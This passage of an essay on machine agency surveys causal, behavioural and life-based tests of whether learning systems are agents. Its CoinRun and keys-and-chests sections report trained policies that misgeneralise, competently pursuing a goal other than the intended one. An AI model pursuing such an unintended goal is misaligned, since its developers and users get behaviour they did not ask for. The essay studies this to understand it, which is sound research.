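If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is at 15 degrees and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent under the causal test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent.

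Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally is not. Suppose engineers freeze DQN's parameters and then reverse the joystick. On screens where the network used to choose "left", it still chooses "left", even though that now moves it right. If the engineers had reversed the joystick before training, training would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

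Under this position, supervised learning seems to pass the test, because the training process adapts to a change in which outputs score well. If people start marking newsletters as junk, retraining will produce a spam filter that blocks newsletters. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) treat the choice of label in classification as a decision and a low loss as the goal. Unlike the instrumental view, the causal test therefore doesn't separate reinforcement learning from supervised learning. The two also differ on bandit problems. Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to a bandit program and find a decision and a utility, while Butlin holds that such programs are generally not agents.

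Butlin counts a frozen policy as an agent because he defines an agent as something that performs actions, and an action as an output that the right kind of learning has brought about. Frozen DQN still moves left because moving left used to lead to points, so it still acts. Butlin also considers defining an agent as anything that can learn instrumental behaviour. On that definition, an untrained network would already be an agent, although its moves are random, and it would stop being one when the engineers froze it. He sees some attraction in this definition but prefers the first.

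He gives two reasons for starting from actions. Agents interest us because they act, and some of an agent's outputs are not actions, so a theory of agency has to explain which ones are. A person who sneezes, for example, produces an output without doing anything on purpose.

Both sides agree that the goal-directedness comes from training, but they disagree about whether the trained network keeps it. After the joystick is reversed, Butlin can say that DQN is trying to score and failing, while Kenton and colleagues can say that it is carrying out a rule that no longer serves any goal. Butlin's description explains why the network makes these particular moves. Kenton and colleagues' description is more useful for predicting what DQN will do next, because we might expect a system that is trying and failing to try something else, and DQN won't.

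Another view is that researchers should call a trained network a "policy" until someone has shown that it is an agent. Researchers were already calling reinforcement learners agents in the mid-1990s, long before today's large networks existed, so the custom can't be based on evidence about what such networks learn. On this view, evidence that a network is an agent has to come from how it works. A network that searches several steps ahead for a way to reach a goal it represents internally would count as an agent, however engineers trained it.

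There are some reasons to think reinforcement learning is more likely than prediction to produce a network that plans. It can reinforce behaviour that nobody could have demonstrated, such as a robot's backflip. Its rewards also leave open how to reach the result, while next-word training corrects the network at every word. None of this shows that any particular network plans. The advice also postpones the question of what agency requires, and it sets a higher standard than minimal agency. DQN doesn't search ahead, and many insects may not either.

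### Adapting without changing a parameter

The causal test excludes frozen policies because they can't adapt, but some networks adapt even with fixed parameters. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next in a changing internal state. They gave it a long series of tasks, with several episodes of each. At every step, the network received its last action and reward along with the new observation. It kept its internal state between episodes of the same task and lost it when a new task began.

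The training program adjusted the parameters to increase the total reward over all episodes of a task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of this research, explains that nobody has to program such a network to explore. Information gained in the first episode brings more reward in later ones, so the training favours exploring early.

Duan and colleagues then tested the network on new tasks without further training. In the bandit tasks, each lever's chance of giving a reward of 1 was a random number between 0 and 1. They compared the network with random pulling and with the Gittins index, which scores each lever by its record and by what another pull might reveal. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandit problems.

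| Task | Random pulls | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 10 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 levers, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In another test, the network had to find a target in a maze it had never seen, using only images. In small mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, which used the same maze and target. The second route was as short as the first or shorter in 91.7 per cent of these mazes, but in only 71.4 per cent of mazes larger than those used in training. Occasionally the network searched for the target again, apparently because it had not retained its location.

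This network seems to pass the causal test. If the experimenter changes which lever gives the most reward or where the target is, the network behaves differently once it has had time to detect the change. Kenton and colleagues' bandit example works the same way, since the program's rule for the second pull depends on the result of the first.

If a mouse passes the test by learning where the cheese is, the network also passes by learning where the target is. One could object that the network's policy hasn't changed, because a single fixed rule determines its next action from everything it has observed in the task, and a new maze only changes the rule's inputs. But one could describe the mouse in the same way, with a fixed rule that determines what it does next from everything it has ever experienced.

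A network can also acquire this ability by imitation. Duan and colleagues' network did worse than the Gittins index with 50 levers and 500 pulls, so they trained the same kind of network by supervised learning on records of the index's choices. The new network performed as well as the index. It finds the best lever in a new set with its parameters fixed, so it passes the causal test, although on the instrumental view it is only a supervised copy.

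*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) trained a transformer to imitate the process of learning. The training data recorded reinforcement learners on many tasks, from their first attempts to their later success, and the transformer learned to predict each action from the history before it. The learners improve over the course of each record, so the action it should predict next is often slightly better than the earlier ones. On a new task, the transformer improved with experience without changes to its parameters, and it needed less experience than the learners it had imitated. The Decision Transformer also learned by predicting actions, but it relied on a user to request a high score.

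DeepMind's adaptive agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), learned from rewards in a huge range of simulated three-dimensional worlds. A task consists of a world, a game and sometimes other players, and different tasks require experimenting, using tools or dividing labour. The system may attempt a task several times. The world resets after each attempt, but the system keeps its memory, so it can use what it learned in later attempts.

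All these networks can adapt only to changes that show up in their inputs, and training prepares them for only some of these. Asking which changes a system can adapt to therefore seems better than asking whether it adapts at all. A network that can solve new mazes might fail if someone reversed its controls, unless its training had included reversed controls.

Richens and Everitt show that adapting to a wide range of changes requires knowledge of causes. They prove that if a system chooses well under a large enough set of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from its choices alone. They do this by mixing changes in different proportions and finding the point at which the best choice switches.

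Suppose carrying an umbrella is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 0.4, and an observer doesn't know the usual chance, r. The observer asks what the system would do if rain were certain on a fraction m of days and the weather were as usual on the rest. If the system switches to carrying an umbrella when m reaches 0.25, then 0.25 + 0.75r = 0.4, so the observer can infer from the system's choices that r is 0.2. If those choices are only nearly optimal, the model reconstructed from them is approximate, and for small shortfalls its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

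These theorems cover only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as labelling pictures or deciding whether to carry an umbrella. They leave out the mouse, Go and driving, the cases in which agency seems clearest.

### The coin at the end of the level

A frozen policy can also do something competently that its training was not meant to teach. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

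When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained network generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, avoiding the enemies and obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network kept its abilities in the new situation but seemed to use them for a different goal.

The network was an actor-critic system whose two parts had learned different things. The critic gave much higher values to scenes at the end of a level, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference. It gave the highest value to the position just in front of the end wall. The researchers then made that wall permeable. An actor that followed the critic's values would have stopped at the wall, but this one kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. Describing this system as two agents is therefore more than a modelling choice, because someone who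 knew only what the critic valued would have predicted the actor's behaviour wrongly.

In another game, a network got rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key it picked up could earn a reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the network still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, not just to open chests.

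More varied training makes the problem in CoinRun much smaller. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and reported that when coins were spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training, the network learned to go for coins anywhere.

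Success rates can be misleading here because a player who ignores the coin will often run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline. The network may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another system, called ACE, kept learning in the test levels without receiving any rewards there. It turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard network stayed stuck.

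It is hard to say what the standard network's goal was. On Kenton and colleagues' account, the training process pursued the coin, and the frozen network has no goal of its own because it doesn't adapt when the coin moves. Butlin can call the network an agent because it learned from the consequences of its moves, but its training doesn't show whether it was aiming for the coin or the right-hand end, since every move that brought it closer to the coin also brought it closer to that end.

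Langosco and colleagues describe the network as trying to move right because this fits what it does. In a simpler grid world, they calculated the probability that a policy was an agent by comparing how well a goal and a fixed rule explained its path. The probability was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. On this approach, a policy can be an agent even if it pursues the wrong goal and can no longer learn.

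## Agency as the best explanation of behaviour

When Langosco and colleagues compare a goal with a fixed rule, they apply Dennett's idea that something is an agent if treating it as one is a good way to predict its behaviour.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to use the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. The design stance is to assume the thing will work as designed, so one can predict that toast will pop up without knowing how the toaster's timer works. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

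*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, represented in the paper by the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo. This network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is short.

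The intentional stance is more than a figure of speech because it yields predictions that can fail. Someone who believes that a chess program wants to win can predict, without reading its code, that it will recapture if its queen is taken, even in a position that has never occurred before. If such predictions kept failing, we would have to stop describing the program as wanting to win. By contrast, nobody uses the saying that the sea wants its beach back to work out the time of high tide.

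One can use the intentional stance without taking a view on what a real agent is. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) take an "as-if" approach. They ask in what sense even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent, and leave open whether it lacks something that true agents have. Dennett goes further. He thinks that any system we can reliably predict by taking the stance has beliefs and desires, and that no further ingredient is needed.

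### Devices and agents in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues used a calculation to choose between stances. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and compared how well two models predicted its moves.

The device model treats the triangle as reacting to its last move and whatever is in the square ahead, which together give 24 possible situations. In each situation, the model starts by giving the four possible moves equal probability, then raises the probability of moves the triangle has already made there. For example, if the triangle turns left the first time it meets a wall while moving up, the probability of left in that situation rises from 1/4 to 2/5. A second left turn raises it to 3/6.

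In the agent model, the triangle wants to reach one of four balloons. It usually makes one of the best moves towards that balloon, but errs at an unknown rate. Each balloon starts with an equal probability of being the goal, and the calculation averages over the possible error rates.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the triangle is an agent. If both models are equally likely at the start, this is

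P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

These probabilities are tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report the negative log likelihood, −ln P(moves | model). Lower is better.

| Path of the triangle | Device model | Agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
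| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the agent model scored 6.85 lower than the device model, which means it gave the moves about e^6.85 ≈ 940 times the probability. By this test, the triangle is almost certainly an agent. The agent model also scored better on the slow route, even though that route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, because a simple reactive rule would have been very unlikely to reach that balloon.

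In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device model had a lower score (64.49) than the ordinary agent model (92.14), so the test classified the triangle as a device. When Orseau and colleagues used an agent model that allowed occasional changes of goal, it scored 30.30, and the test classified the triangle as an agent. This kind of test can therefore miss an agent if the observer's model of agents is too narrow.

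Another limit is that Bayes' rule only compares the explanations supplied, so it can favour one even when none of them explains the behaviour. On the random path, the odds favour the device model by about 12 to 1, although neither model explains the path. A model that gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6 over the 100 steps, slightly better than either of them.

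The result for following walls also depends on which goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but their agent model excluded that explanation because its only goals were balloons. They reply that the apparent agency disappears once one sees the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That seems right in this case, but the result would have been closer if the observer had included wall avoidance among the goals.

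### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how much evidence a system's behaviour gives that it is pursuing a particular goal. They don't assume that an agent is competent. For every average level of success that a system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. Such a policy has maximum entropy, which means that it assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system and compare its predictions with blind guessing:

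MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π_maxent(D | Pa) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

MEG is the maximum entropy goal-directedness of the policy π towards a given goal. D is a decision, Pa is what the system observes before making it, and |D| is the number of options. π_maxent is one of the maximum entropy policies, and the maximum is over all of them. The sum covers all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

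Suppose a mouse is equally likely to see cheese on its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese and 0.2 to going away, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A random guess gives each option a probability of 0.5, so its average is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference between the two, −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0.

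A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always finding it. They note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff squares between them, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. In the first experiment, they replaced a growing share of the best policy's moves with random ones, and the policy's score fell towards 0.

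In the second experiment, the policies were still optimal, but the task was made easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The scores for the true goal fell, because when many policies would do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a system was trying to. The scores stayed high for the goal that best explained each policy, which was found using a small neural network to represent possible goals. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it behaved as though those were its only goal.

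This measure compares a goal with chance, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a mechanical rule. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating would score 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. Someone who considers thermostats too simple to be agents would have to add a rival explanation to the comparison, as Orseau and colleagues do.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

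A common objection to judging agency by behaviour is that one can invent a goal to fit anything. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

McGregor and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their framework, an observer ascribes to a system both a goal and possibly false beliefs about the world. The observer can ascribe to any deterministic system the belief that a single departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. Given that belief, its actual behaviour is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues also show that no goal can make a behaviour that involves chance uniquely optimal, because such a behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones that would succeed equally often. They see the result as a challenge to tests like that of Orseau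 and colleagues, since it means that an observer cannot recognise agents by a special kind of behaviour.

One reply is to penalise goals that take long to describe. Orseau and colleagues describe a version of their test in which the prior weight of an explanation halves with every bit needed to write it down. A goal of making exactly the 25 moves that took the triangle in circles predicts them perfectly, but listing them takes 50 bits, two for each choice among four directions. Its prior weight is therefore 2⁻⁵⁰, the same as the probability of the moves under blind guessing. As a negative log likelihood this is about 34.7, far worse than the device model's 18.01. A goal that merely restates what the system did is thus no better than guessing, while "reach the magenta balloon" is short and still predicts many moves.

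MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness towards states of the world, such as the position of the cheese, and exclude the system's own outputs from the goal. If the goal could refer to outputs, every deterministic system could get the highest score. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

Even after excluding invented goals, many reasonable ones can explain the same behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a second mouse makes the goal harder to identify. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing to mislead its rival, and working out which requires a theory of what each mouse thinks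 the other will do. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

Arghal and colleagues list the conditions under which an observer could identify a system's goal from its behaviour alone. The observer would have to see everything relevant and be free to design new environments, and the system would have to pursue its goal perfectly in all of them. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

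These are good reasons to doubt that behaviour reveals exactly which goal a system has, but weaker reasons to doubt that it can reveal whether the system has a goal at all. A mouse has a goal whether it is pursuing cheese in particular or food in general. An experimenter can also settle some questions about which goal it has, for example by replacing the cheese with bread.

### Accidental success

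Another objection is that a system may produce a good result by accident. Kenton and colleagues discuss a rock that happens to fit a pipe and stops the water perfectly. The rock scores 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure because it has only one option and ln 1 = 0.

A toy car that always turns right is a harder case because it could have turned left. If the cheese is always on the right, the car scores 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the car finds it only half the time and scores 0. Variation in the environment shows that the car found the cheese by accident, and an observer who hasn't seen any variation can't tell the car from the mouse.

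MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their score describes a system only under the conditions tested, so it can change greatly when those conditions change. Two almost identical policies may get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment, as the causal test does, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

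Behavioural measures can also miss a real goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse in a maze without any cheese. Since the mouse can't find cheese whatever it does, determined searching counts as no better than wandering, and both score 0. They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure, which takes a system's abilities into account, might handle such cases better. But that measure is undefined when the best possible result is no better than a random one, as in this maze. MacDermott and colleagues seem right to caution, more generally, that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goals, not a lack of goals.

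### The giant lookup table

Suppose someone made a table of the best move for every possible history of a game, and a machine played only by looking up the right row. The machine would play exactly like a brilliant player, so any test based only on behaviour has to count it as an agent. This seems wrong to many people because the machine doesn't work anything out.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would, instead of comparing how well different stances predict its behaviour. The table would seem to pass this test too. It has to keep a record of the game so far to find the right row, and an observer could interpret each record as the belief a rational player would have after that history.

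One might object instead that the table knows nothing about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that makes this hard to maintain. By a world model they mean an approximation of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
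- The system observes the whole state, receives a goal as part of its input, and always makes the same choice for the same goal and history.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the system's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

They show that anyone who can put goals to such a system can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

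|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose the true probability is 0.2 and the system does at least 80 per cent as well as possible, so δ is 0.2. With n = 41, the error is at most √(0.32/32) = 0.1. With n = 4,001, it is at most 0.01. Even a system that often fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences of sub-goals. The proof uses only a small set of goals, so the system doesn't need to be good at everything.

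The method is to have the system bet, so that an observer can infer a probability from its choices even though it never states one. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, and the observer wants to know how often a push opens it. The observer asks the robot to push the door 20 times and to choose, by its first move, whether to aim for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. If the true probability that a push opens the door is 0.35, a perfect robot picks "more than k" for k = 6, which has a probability of about 0.58. For k = 7 it switches to "at most k", which has a probability of about 0.60. The switch at 7 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.35.

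Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on systems they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The estimates became more accurate as the systems learned to handle longer sequences. The method worked even though every system failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption.

The theorem doesn't apply to a system that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that if a system is optimal for goals it must achieve in the next step, one can learn nothing about the environment's probabilities from its choices. This fits Butlin's view that sensitivity to later consequences is important, although the theorem is about what a system can achieve, not how it learned.

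*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to systems that choose partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe, provided that δ is below 1/2. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the system. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains that the system mostly moves at random until it happens to reach the right states. It needs to know the probabilities only for its first choice, which is between the two bets, and it may achieve its goal without being able to tell.

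The theorem concerns a system's choices, not its internal workings, so it applies to the lookup table. A table that succeeds at enough goals contains a world model in the sense that an outsider could calculate one from its rows. But Richens and colleagues stress that they have proved only that the policy encodes the model, not that the system uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The table contains a model in that weak sense, while R-Max contains one in a stronger sense because it uses its model to choose each action.

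The theorem therefore answers the objection that the table has no knowledge, but not the objection that it does no reasoning. A defender of behavioural tests can reply that nobody could build the table, because it would need rows for every possible goal, and Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. Any real machine that did as well would have to use something much more compact than a list, so behaviour can still be good evidence of agency in the machines that exist. But this is a weaker claim than Dennett's, because it treats behaviour as a sign of agency rather than as what agency consists in.

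### MENACE and levels of description

Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative because the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and prior weights. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also make agency depend on how someone describes a system. They call the set of features that a description takes into account a level of abstraction. At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

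1. Interactivity, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
2. Autonomy, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus.
3. Adaptability, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi and Sanders's "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" is about whether something without a mind can be a moral agent, but its criteria concern agency in general. One example is MENACE, Donald Michie's matchbox machine for playing noughts and crosses, which appears to learn at one level of abstraction and only to follow rules at another.

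Suppose the box for the empty board contains 12 beads, four each for opening in the centre, in a corner and on an edge. The machine then chooses among the three openings with equal probability. The beads don't change during a game, so to someone who watches only one game, the machine follows a fixed rule with an element of chance, and at this level it is not adaptable.

Now suppose Michie adds three beads of the winning colour after each win, and the machine wins five games that it opened in the centre. The box then holds 19 centre beads out of 27, and the probability of a centre opening has risen from 33 to 70 per cent. Someone who records the moves over many games without looking in the boxes sees the machine change how it plays, so at this level it is adaptable.

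A third observer opens the boxes and counts the beads. This observer sees the counts change under two fixed rules, drawing a bead at random and adding three after a win. Because the rules stay the same, the machine no longer seems adaptable to this observer.

Whether MENACE is autonomous also depends on how it is described. The boxes can't do anything until a person draws a bead, so it can change without an outside stimulus only if that person counts as part of the machine.

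The third observer's account is compatible with MENACE having learned. A mouse's cells obey the same laws of chemistry before and after it learns where the cheese is. If fixed rules at a lower level prevented learning at a higher one, nothing would ever learn. The observers also don't contradict each other, because the changing bead counts explain the changing openings.

### Does "relative to a frame" mean "arbitrary"?

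Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices. They adopt a four-condition definition of agency, due largely to the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors, and argue that each condition requires a choice.

1. An agent must have a boundary. When someone uses a stick, one could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. With a learning program, one could draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only around its last few layers, and the best policy may differ between the two.
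2. An agent must be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, but a wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues' way of locating the source depends on which variables one records, as their actor-critic example showed.
3. An agent must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees would fit the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. To exclude such goals, one needs a principle about which goals are meaningful.
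4. An agent must adapt what it does to what it observes. A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. It isn't adaptive if one regards it as a single fixed rule.

An agent has to meet all four conditions, so Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something is an agent depends on the frame. They add that the choices making up a frame are arbitrary.

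The argument that agency depends on a frame of reference is convincing, but it does not show that agency is arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train moving at 100 is travelling at 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track. Neither figure is arbitrary, because the speed is a matter of fact once the frame is fixed. There can also be a good reason to choose one frame over another. A ticket inspector who wants to catch up with the passenger, for example, has a good reason to use the carriage.

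The comparison with physics is imperfect because physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues give no such rule and leave a mathematical definition of their frames to future work. This makes it harder to show that two people who disagree about whether a system is an agent are describing the same facts in different ways.

Several frames can be possible without being equally good. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a way to choose between frames, but leave open which principles are defensible. Judged by predictive power, the frame in which a rock wants to convince people that it is a rock does badly, because it predicts nothing about the rock that physics doesn't predict better.

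Some verdicts also hold across many frames. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable on the agent model as on the device model. An observer who started with odds of 100 to 1 against an agent would still end up favouring one by more than 9 to 1. On the random path, though, modest prior confidence that the triangle was an agent would reverse the verdict. In some cases, such as when the triangle changed direction, the choice of goals matters more than the prior. Checking which verdicts hold under reasonable changes in the frame helps show how much of an answer comes from the observer.

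A deeper difficulty is that an observer with unlimited computing power could predict everything from physics and would gain nothing from the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues run into a version of this problem when the observer considers every possible program as a device and ignores how long it takes to run. Some of those devices will contain a general procedure for working out what an agent with any given goal would do. Describing an agent as a device then takes a description that is longer by at most the length of that procedure, so the advantage of the agent description is limited. They suggest counting computing time as well, or using a prior that reflects the observer's own limits.

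If agency were only a convenience for observers who can't calculate fast enough, it would disappear for an observer who could. A defender of Dennett can reply that such an observer would still overlook something. Three chess programs with completely different code may all recapture the queen, whatever computer runs them. An observer who calculated each move from the circuits would predict all three moves correctly but miss what the programs have in common, which is that recapturing helps them win. That similarity exists whether or not anyone needs it to make a prediction.

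## Stricter and graded notions of agency

Many learning systems are agents if a system counts as one whenever the best short explanation of its behavior is that it wants something, as when we say a chess program makes its moves because it wants to win. Some philosophers think this standard is too weak. They think a chess program lacks something that people have and bacteria may have too. The three main arguments that no present learning system is an agent are based on life, the origin of the system's goals, and mental states. These arguments are independent, so refuting one does not refute the others.

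### The argument from life

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde test their ideas on simple cases. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors aren't actions because they answer to no aim of hers. A kitten huddled against its mother gets the warmth it needs, but the mother is the one doing something. A bacterium that swims towards food produces the movement itself and needs the result, so it acts. They conclude that an agent must meet three conditions:

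1. Individuality: it distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line.
2. Interactional asymmetry: it is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
3. Normativity: it regulates this exchange according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

Asymmetry is harder to define than it looks. It can't simply mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor can it mean dominating the course of events, because gravity governs a diver's fall just as it governs the fall of someone who slips off a cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define it as control over the conditions of the exchange:

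dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third adds that the system changes some of those conditions, p, over some interval T. The diver does this when she pushes off from the rock, and afterwards she falls as any object would.

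A robot or a game-playing program could plausibly meet this condition. The other two are more demanding, because Barandiaran and colleagues trace both to the way a living thing maintains itself. In a cell, the membrane holds the chemical reactions together, and the reactions rebuild the membrane. Each process would run down without the others, and this mutual dependence settles what belongs to the cell. It also settles what is good or bad for the cell, since some conditions keep the network going and others destroy it. The argument against learning systems is then:

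1. An agent must set its own boundary, and its norms must arise from what keeps it going.
2. People decide where a learning system begins and ends, and the system doesn't keep itself going by succeeding at its task.
3. Therefore no present learning system is an agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues support the first premise with a regress argument. If an agent's identity depended on an observer, the observer's identity would depend on another observer, and so on. But this shows only that something must have an identity that no observer conferred on it, not that every agent must.

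Some cases also don't fit the link between norms and survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so stinging doesn't help the bee survive. The colony could be the real agent, but the bee seems to be acting too. People on hunger strike also risk their survival for a cause. Barandiaran and colleagues can accommodate the hunger striker, because they allow norms that sustain a psychological or social form of life rather than a body. They say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that their conditions don't mention being alive.

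A machine could still qualify, and the closest candidate may be a reinforcement learner that is still in training. Its tendency to make a certain move lasts only while the move brings reward, and it gets the reward only because it has the tendency. That is a little like a habit that maintains itself. But the learner's parameters don't decay when unused, so a stored copy of DQN would be the same after ten years, whereas a cell would not survive that long without food. A robot that looks for its charger helps keep itself running, but it doesn't rebuild its motors, and they don't fall apart when it is switched off.

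The second premise therefore seems true of today's systems, so the argument depends on the first. The first premise identifies a real difference, since things can go well or badly for a bacterium but, as far as anyone can tell, not for DQN. That difference doesn't settle whether a system needs something at stake to act toward a goal. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy, but showing that agency began with self-maintenance doesn't show that it requires self-maintenance.

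### The argument from borrowed goals

A bacterium's goals are its own, whereas a spam filter's goals seem to belong to the people who built it. This suggests an argument that doesn't mention self-maintenance:

1. An agent pursues goals of its own.
2. Designers choose a learning system's reward or labels, so its goals are theirs.
3. Therefore no present learning system is an agent.

Popa argues for the second premise in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). Her main example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. If the patient's messages are ambiguous, the program may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the patient to get help. The program may have learned the warning signs itself and may set its own smaller goals, but erring on the side of caution makes sense only because the designers wanted people to seek help.

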